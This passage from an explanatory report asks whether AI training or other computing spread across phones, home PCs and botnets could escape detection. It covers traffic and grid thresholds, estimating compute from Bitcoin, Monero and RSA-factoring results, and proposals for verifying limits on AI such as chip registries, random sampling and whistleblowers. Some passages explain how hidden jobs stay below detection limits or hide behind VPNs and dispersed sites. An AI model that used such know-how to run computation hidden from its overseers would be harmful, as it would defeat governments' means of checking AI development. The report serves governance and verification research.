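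Google DeepMind's newer method is also designed for data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In DiLoCo, one slow participant can hold up all the others. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program instead collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, one part of the model at a time. The other groups keep training, and a failed group can rejoin later.

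In a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The lower figure is still 14 times a typical home upload speed. The technical paper also describes a simulation of 2.4 million chips, in which dividing them into 16 groups kept 86% of their capacity in useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. Each group represented a computing cluster rather than a home.

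Other researchers are trying to make each participant's share small enough for consumer hardware. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divided a small text model into blocks that could be trained separately. Each worker needed only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. In one test, three machines connected over the public internet exchanged 15 gigabytes.

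In the simulations, the model was almost as good when 86% of updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but its quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60% did. That could be a problem for home computers, since volunteers' desktops are available only about 60% of the time by Anderson's figure.

### Which jobs leave traffic, and who can see it?

Devices can also share AI work other than training. For INTELLECT-2, over 800 machines or groups of machines generated attempts at solving problems, and other machines used those attempts to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much computation as the training itself. At one byte per parameter, each new version of a model that size is a 32-gigabyte download, but a device sends back only text.

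| Kind of job | Traffic at each device |
|---|---|
| Searching recordings or mining cryptocurrency | Small files or messages |
| Generating text with an AI model | A large download for each new version, small uploads |
| Training separate copies of a model | Large uploads and downloads at every exchange |
| Training one model split between devices | Intermediate results at every step |

An internet provider can see how much data each home sends, when it sends it and which addresses it contacts. The provider could also look for an unexplained rise in the total for all its customers. Suppose homes normally upload an average of 1.5 gigabytes a day and the provider knows this baseline to within 1%. By the earlier formula, a hidden job is certain to show if it adds more than about 2%, or 0.03 gigabytes a day per home. A job that uploads as much as INTELLECT-1 would reach that limit if one in every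 10,000 homes took part.

The small model on phones would be harder to detect. A phone that worked for six hours a night would make eight exchanges and upload 1.6 gigabytes, as much as backing up a few videos. At that rate, the total would reach the limit only if about one home in 50 had such a phone. SETI@home's traffic would be far too small to show in the total, even if every home took part.

Encryption hides the content of messages but not their timing, size or the addresses at each end. For example, *CoCoSpot* (2019) describes a system that used features such as the sequence of message lengths to recognise botnets' control connections, including encrypted ones. It recognised over 88% of the connections from more than 20 botnets, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. But the system compared connections with labelled examples from known botnets, and an investigator wouldn't have such examples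 for a new computing job.

Kimwolf encrypts its DNS lookups as well as its other messages. The home's internet provider therefore can't read the domain name in a lookup, but it can see which address the device contacts next, and the DNS operator can still read the name. Infoblox says it may have missed some Aisuru devices because they sent encrypted lookups to Google instead.

The company that hosts a job's central server can see much more of the job's traffic than any home's internet provider can, because every participant connects to that server. For example, Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service. If a million phones each sent 1.6 gigabytes a day to one place, the incoming traffic would average about 150 gigabits per second, 1,500 times the capacity of the connection that SETI@home filled at Berkeley.

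Participants can also exchange updates directly or use several hosting companies. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a training run split among several cloud providers, but that detecting it would be difficult unless the providers shared information. In 2025, they found that no training system was yet fully independent of central coordination.

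## Can the amount of computing be inferred from its results?

When people publish the results of a computation, outsiders can sometimes work out how much computing it took without measuring power, heat or traffic. They need to know how much computing an average result requires. For Bitcoin mining, anyone can calculate that average from public data.

### Counting Bitcoin's guesses

Miners compete to add the next block, a batch of transactions, to Bitcoin's public record. A miner puts the block's data through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the number is below a target, the miner wins new bitcoins. If not, the miner changes the input slightly and tries again. Nobody knows how to predict which inputs will produce a number below the target, so the miner has to compute the hash for each one.

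The difficulty, D, measures how low the target is. At a difficulty of 1, about one guess in 2^32 (4.3 billion) succeeds, and at difficulty D about one in D × 2^32. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism*, give the resulting estimate:

hash rate = D × 2^32 / average time between blocks.

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) provides a recent example. From 14 to 27 November 2026 the difficulty was 134.82 trillion, and 2,016 blocks arrived an average of 558 seconds apart. The hash rate was therefore

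134.82 × 10^12 × 2^32 / 558 = 1.038 × 10^21 guesses per second.

Blocks arrive at random, so a short count can mislead. For N blocks, the typical error is about 1/√N.

| Period at ten minutes per block | Blocks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 | 41% |
| One day | 144 | 8% |
| Two weeks | 2,016 | 2% |
| One year | 52,560 | 0.4% |

EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reports that miners found only 128 blocks in the last 24 hours of that November period, with one wait of 98 minutes between blocks. An estimate from those blocks alone puts the hash rate 17% below the two-week average. But even at a constant hash rate, chance would produce a day that slow about once every two months and a wait that long about once every eight months.

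Errors in the recorded times have little effect on the estimate. Bowden, Keeler and colleagues (2018) found in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* that 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks had a timestamp earlier than the previous block's. The network rejects timestamps more than two hours in the future, and a two-hour error over 13 days would change the estimate by only 0.6%.

Bitcoin's total hash rate includes every miner who competes for blocks, hidden or not, but it can't reveal a small miner. At the speed Symantec measured, the 1.9 million PCs in the ZeroAccess botnet would supply about one 360-millionth of today's total.

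### From guesses to electricity

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), whose index the EIA used for its estimate of American mining, calculates electricity use as

power = hash rate × energy per guess × overhead for cooling and other equipment.

The energy per guess depends on the machine, and the public record doesn't show which machines found the blocks. CCAF assumes that miners use only machines that earn at least the cost of their electricity, at 5 cents per kWh.

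EconoTimes puts mining revenue on 23 November at $29.36 a day for every 10^15 guesses per second. At $0.05 per kWh, that would buy 587 kWh of electricity, so a machine breaks even if it uses about 24.5 joules per trillion guesses. The table applies CCAF's two extreme cases to the November hash rate. The figure of 10 joules per trillion guesses for the best machines is an assumption.

| Case | Joules per trillion guesses | Overhead | Power |
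|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the most efficient machine | 10 | 1% | 10.5 GW |
| Everyone uses the least efficient machine that breaks even | 24.5 | 20% | 30.5 GW |

Knowing the hash rate to within about 2% therefore gives electricity use only to within a factor of three. CCAF's best guess, which lies between the extremes, assumes a mix of profitable machines, with more weight on newer ones. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) explains that CCAF introduced this weighting in 2023, after finding that its index had at times overestimated electricity use. The earlier version had given old machines too much weight, especially in 2021, when mining was unusually profitable.

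The break-even rule works worst for hidden miners, because many of them, like the operators of ZeroAccess, don't pay for their electricity.

### Finding out where the miners are

Most miners join pools, and a pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. For its map of mining, CCAF asked a few pools for their hash rate by country and scaled up the result. These pools covered 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate between September 2019 and January 2022.

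Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through another address. CCAF says Germany and Ireland consistently had high shares on the map, although it knows of no meaningful mining in either country.

China's share changed too quickly for the map to be accurate throughout. The government banned mining in June 2021. The first two figures below come from The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021), and the others come from CCAF.

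| Month | China's estimated share of the hash rate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% |
| September 2021 | over 20% |

Part of the fall before the ban may have come from adding a mainly American pool to the sample. CCAF doubts that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites within a month to explain the jump in September. More likely, many had been mining all summer behind foreign addresses and then became less careful. CCAF's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) again describes China as a major mining hub, and CCAF gives its share as 21.11%.

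These miners also dispersed their machines. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* quotes an industry insider saying that miners avoid using too much energy in one place so that the electricity company won't notice. CCAF's newer *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) relies on a survey of miners, which people mining illegally have good reason not to answer.

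An internet shutdown can show where miners are even if they hide their addresses. Kazakhstan, then one of the largest mining countries, cut its internet for several days during protests in January 2022. Bitcoin's hash rate fell by a little over a tenth, according to news reports at the time.

A single day's blocks could not have established a fall that size, because the difference between two daily estimates has a typical error of about 12%. An estimate from five days of blocks has an error of about 4%, so a 12% fall would be reasonably clear if the earlier hash rate was well known. Pools can measure their own members' hash rates much faster because they ask miners to send in near misses, which meet an easier target and are far more numerous than blocks.

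This is better evidence than the fall in Iran's electricity demand during its shutdowns, because closing offices and factories doesn't directly change the hash rate. But a power cut at the mines would have the same effect as an internet cut.

### Coinhive's share of Monero

Coinhive was a service that mined Monero in website visitors' browsers, sometimes without their knowledge. Website owners added its code to their pages, and Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds.

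Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, searched about 138 million web domains and found mining code on fewer than 0.08% of them. This count didn't show how much mining visitors' devices did. Monero's public record didn't show it directly either, because Monero is designed to hide who receives payments.

The researchers instead compared the jobs that Coinhive gave to browsers with the blocks that later appeared:

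1. They connected to Coinhive's 32 servers as if they were visitors and asked for a new job every half second.
2. Each job contained a fingerprint of the transactions in the proposed block, including the payment to Coinhive. Coinhive had slightly altered the jobs to stop others from using them, but the researchers worked out how to reverse this.
3. When a new Monero block appeared, they calculated its fingerprint. If it matched one of the jobs, Coinhive's visitors had mined the block.

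Over four weeks, a median of 8.5 of Monero's roughly 720 daily blocks, or 1.18%, were matched to Coinhive. Monero's total hash rate was 462 million guesses per second, so Coinhive's was about 5.5 million. The true figure may have been slightly higher, because the researchers' equipment was sometimes offline.

Four weeks of blocks are enough to estimate Coinhive's hash rate to within about 7%, but the number of devices is uncertain by a factor of five because nobody outside Coinhive knew how fast the devices were. Rüth and colleagues assumed that a browser makes 20 to 100 guesses per second, and calculated that Coinhive needed between 58,000 and 292,000 people mining at any moment.

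Coinhive closed in March 2019. The same method could work for another service that gives its jobs to anyone who asks, but not for a botnet that gives them only to infected machines.

### Malware's share of Monero

For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about 4.5 million malware samples, of which 1.2 million were miners or programs that supported them. They examined the samples and ran some in isolation to extract the addresses of the wallets that received the proceeds. They then looked up how much the mining pools had paid each wallet.

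They grouped samples that shared a wallet or other infrastructure into campaigns. At least 2,235 campaigns had earned about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.37% of all the coins in circulation, worth roughly $58 million. One campaign, which they named Freebuf, had earned 22% of these earnings.

After Freebuf's wallets were reported, one pool banned two of them and disclosed that miners had connected to those wallets from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. Address counts are only a rough guide to how many machines were infected, as the varying counts for Kimwolf showed. Some criminals also route all their machines' work through a proxy, so the machines appear to the pool as a single miner.

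The 4.37% estimate of malware's share of the coins is probably too low. It leaves out malware that nobody had collected and payments from minergate, a pool that doesn't publish them. The researchers found 4,980 email addresses that malware used to mine there. But a criminal's wallet could also have received coins from machines the criminal owned.

A share of the coins also differs from a share of the computing. Four of the ten most profitable campaigns began in 2014, when mining a coin took much less computing than it did in 2018. To estimate the number of guesses, an observer would have to match each payment with the mining difficulty at the time.

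Monero periodically changes its mining algorithm to discourage specialised hardware, which forces miners to update their software. About 72% of the campaigns had stopped by the time of the April 2018 change, 89% by October 2018 and 96.5% by March 2019. Many operators apparently failed to update the infected machines. Some campaigns would have ended anyway, and those that stopped in March may just have been slow to update.

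### When a better method makes the result cheaper

Cryptocurrency mining is easy to measure from its results because we know roughly how many guesses a block takes. Most other computing jobs are harder to measure because someone can find a method that needs fewer operations, and outsiders may not know about it.

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large public number that is the product of two primes. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the two primes, but the primes don't show how much work it took to find them.

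In 1994 about 600 volunteers factored the 129-digit number RSA-129, using around 1,600 machines over eight months and a supercomputer for the final step. In 1996 another team factored the slightly longer RSA-130 with a fraction of the computing because the team used a newer method, the number field sieve. An observer judging by length alone would have wrongly inferred that RSA-130 took more computing.

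Two more records followed within 16 days in September 2026, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

| Number | Year | Length | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 1994 | 426 bits | 5,000 years on a machine doing a million instructions per second |
| RSA-250 | 2020 | 829 bits | 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 2026 | 862 bits | not disclosed |
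| RSA-896 | 2026 | 896 bits | 30 years on one graphics processor |

*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. Lu works for the AI company Cognition. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) reports that graphics processors and AI agents helped with the factorization. According to Scientific American, Lu gave few details and said, perhaps as a joke, that he had used only pencil and paper. The factors are correct whatever method he used, so they don't show how much computing he needed.

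More is known about RSA-896. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, gives its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026) and says he found them with Claude on 19 September. Ivezic reports that Weis used idle graphics processors. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Eisele writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and that the job took ten days.

An observer could have tried to infer the hardware from the 2020 record, RSA-250. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work, or roughly 18,000 core-years. Finishing in ten days would require about 660,000 processor cores, so the observer might have suspected a botnet of 100,000 or more PCs. Weis's job needed an average of only about 1,100 graphics processors, which would draw 1.1 megawatts at a kilowatt each.

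The observer would also have had to guess that the work took ten days. A result can indicate the total amount of work, but the same work could take a few machines years or many machines a day.

The amount of computing needed for factoring has already changed again. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor keys of that length with less computing. The best published method shows how much computing would be enough for a result, but somebody with an unpublished method could have used less.

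### Estimating an AI model's training from its ability

The amount of computing used to train an AI model is easy to estimate if its developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For a secret model, an observer might instead test its abilities and compare them with those of models whose training is known.

That comparison becomes unreliable as training methods improve, because a newer model can reach the same ability with less computing. An observer who doesn't allow for this will tend to overestimate how much computing was used.

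If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to between a third and a sixth of the previous year's amount each year, an observer who compared a new model with two-year-old ones would overestimate its training computation by a factor of 9 to 36. Correcting for the average rate of progress would help, but a particular developer may be ahead of or behind the average. A developer can also save computing by training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

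Dispersed training could cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of a million phones, merging many separate copies of the model wasted about 90% of the work. An observer who assumed ordinary training would therefore underestimate the computation by a factor of about ten. The observer couldn't tell from the model's abilities alone whether it was trained in a data center or on a network of phones.

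All of these estimates require a result that outsiders can examine. Bitcoin miners have to publish a block to be paid, and Weis had no reason to hide the factors of a challenge number. But a spy agency that factored a real key would want to keep using it secretly, and a developer could train a forbidden model and use it only internally, so outsiders might never see a result from which to estimate the computation.

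## What do plans to verify limits on AI do about scattered chips?

Outsiders may never see a forbidden AI model, so most plans for limiting AI rely on checking hardware. Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to focus on hardware. It is detectable, because frontier training has needed large, power-hungry clusters of chips. It is excludable, meaning sellers can refuse to supply it to someone. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and operations. And very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because they take up so little space.

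The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity instead of chips. Power stations are hard to hide, but electricity has many uses and is difficult to trace through the grid to everyone who uses it. High-end AI chips have far fewer uses, so inspectors can account for them without prying into so much unrelated activity.

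### Declared and undeclared computing

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, assume that developers and chip owners declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors then have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did known data centers do anything they haven't declared?
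4. Does anyone have hidden data centers or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips"?

The International Atomic Energy Agency makes a similar distinction between whether declarations about nuclear material are correct and whether they are complete. A violator would choose whichever kind of cheating was least likely to be caught, so good answers to the first three questions don't help much if inspectors can't answer the fourth.

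Baker and colleagues limit their plan to computing that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The chips can be in many places, provided that one organisation controls them. For example, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30% of their 8-bit peak would do about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

A much lower limit would affect ordinary households. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would require proof that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. At the same ratio, 2,000 H100s are equivalent to about 6,000 gaming cards, although slow connections would make cards in separate homes much slower. At 300 watts each, the 6,000 cards would draw 1.8 megawatts. That is less than a thousandth of the load that is certain to show on a 100-gigawatt grid whose baseline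 is known to within 1%.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so if one failed, the others would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would check declared work | How it would deal with undeclared chips | Needs energy or heat data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Chips refuse to run unapproved work | No |
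| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Inspectors track chips, or sealed servers refuse unapproved work | No |
| Sensors | Meters measure power draw and similar signals | Same as for network taps | Yes, at known sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report hidden chips | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Inspectors question staff | No |
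| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Same methods | Not necessarily |

Energy data from the sensors can be useful once inspectors know where the chips are. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, or 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the sensors show that all the chips were busy but the declared jobs needed only 228,000 chip-hours, 12,000 are unexplained, the equivalent of 500 chips running all day. Inspectors would need to know how much power the declared jobs should take, and a small enough discrepancy would fall within the margin of error. This method can't find a chip without a sensor.

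Baker and colleagues consider 15 methods only supplementary, because each is either too limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. These include satellite imaging, both visible and infrared, and site inspections. Satellite images can suggest which sites to inspect, but they don't show what the chips there are computing. Both methods are becoming less useful as training spread over many small clusters becomes more successful.

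The technical layers are far from ready. Baker and colleagues, drawing on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, say that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. The security features in current AI chips are probably too weak, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has several times that much AI hardware.

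The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. Their strength depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people but only 18% with 20. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would weaken these layers.

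Baker and colleagues address consumer devices in a footnote. If networks of thousands of these devices could train powerful models, the on-chip and off-chip layers would no longer be enough, because those layers cover only AI chips. The researchers think the layers based on people could still work, since such a network would probably involve many accomplices. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any attempt to pool large amounts of consumer hardware.

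Neither pair of claims comes with much evidence. The argument about accomplices seems to apply better to networks of people who knowingly contribute to a forbidden project than to botnets, because the owners of machines in a botnet don't know about the job and can't report its purpose. Even so, security companies found several of the botnets described earlier without an insider's help.

### Following chips from the factory

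Scher and Thiergart give several reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for sites. They point out that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, while roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had capacities above 10 megawatts. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the same computing will need about 1.1 megawatts in five years.

They also argue that a search for data centers would mostly find ones that do little AI work. When they wrote in 2024, over 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since. Chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict, and fewer than 20 factories can make the advanced ones.

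Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the location and owner of a random sample, from manufacture until destruction. If a fraction x of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − x)^n.

If a register lists 20 million AI chips and 20,000 of them, or 0.1%, are not where their owners say, a sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This works only if the register is complete, so inspectors would have to trace chips sold before it began. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of these older chips, but not necessarily all.

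Ansari rates chip registries and software that checks a chip's location as achievable in the near term. The software times the chip's replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Meters built into chips to count operations are much further off, since they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

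Tracking is much less useful for phones and gaming PCs. An AI chip missing from its declared data center arouses suspicion, but a phone taking part in a hidden job is still where it should be, in its owner's pocket or on a charger, so a register of phones would show nothing unusual. There are also far more phones than AI chips to track.

Sampling might still work if inspectors examined the software on each phone instead of its location. If a million of the world's 5 billion phones were running a hidden job, a random sample of 15,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking that many phones is manageable, but getting access to phones in every country and recognising the program would be harder. Owners would also have to agree to the checks, or their governments would have to force them. Scher and Thiergart warn that reducing the risk from pooled consumer hardware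 could cause major privacy problems.

### Does scattered hardware undermine the rules?

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and an analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) that decentralised computing is much harder to track than nuclear facilities.

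Kryś and colleagues expect new training methods to make large training runs harder to detect and to stop. They see different problems in training by large companies and by online communities. They expect companies to split runs among several of their own data centers, mainly because the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and that much power is hard to get in one place. A company that does this is still one organisation that a government can order to stop.

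A community project may have no central organisation to shut down. But such projects have so far openly recruited participants and published their models, so a government could easily notice them. The hardest case for verification is a secret project on scattered devices, and the public projects are weak evidence about whether anyone could run one.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on AI chips to remain relevant, because the new methods reduce the communication between chips but not the amount of computing, and because large companies can adopt any improvement that community projects make.

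Epoch AI is more reassuring about scale, because it doubts that projects training AI over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. But it points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on those projects staying behind.

A rule that applies only to the most powerful models may remain workable while projects that train over the internet are far behind, but a fixed compute threshold is easier for them to reach. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the largest internet training runs grew 20-fold a year from there, they would reach that threshold in about a year, or in about two years at 5-fold growth.

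Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach forever, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to achieve it. They see the purpose of verification as overseeing the newest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build something similar.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. His *It's Just Distributed Computing* describes AI as a general function of connected computers rather than a separate technology. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) argues that governing AI would require oversight of nearly all computing, and that current proposals tend to be unworkable or to concentrate too much power. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that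 an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide".

Mueller's argument is strongest for consumer devices. A phone's neural processor sorts photos and could also contribute to a forbidden job, so controlling the forbidden job means monitoring the photo sorting too. The argument is weaker for frontier training, which still depends on specialised chips from a few factories. The United States already restricts exports of those chips without controlling everyone's computer, though some get through. The strength of his argument depends largely on how much frontier training ordinary devices could do. Training used about 0.5% of phones' peak speed in the earlier estimate, which suggests that they are a poor substitute for now.

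The Internet Governance Project also objects that rival states may refuse inspections that expose their hardware and software, and that nobody could easily punish a large state for breaking the agreement. Better technology wouldn't solve these political problems. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement largely outside their plan.

### Running models instead of training them

Most of these plans focus on training, but a model can also become more capable when it uses more computing to answer each question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU threshold, the now-revoked American reporting rule, and Britain's voluntary approach all ignore the computing used to run models. It adds that developers can now compress some abilities into models small enough for consumer hardware.

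Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting models while they run. For 15 of them, at least one major company already uses the underlying technology. But he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. His ratings draw on evidence from large commercial providers, so they don't cover models that people run on their own devices. A second reviewer checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

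Scattered devices are better suited to running a model than to training one. If the model fits on one phone, that phone can answer questions without exchanging updates with others. In the earlier estimates, phones kept about 6% of their peak speed when working independently, twelve times as much as when training. The largest models wouldn't fit on a phone, but a phone running a small forbidden model would use about as much power as one running the manufacturer's own model of the same size.
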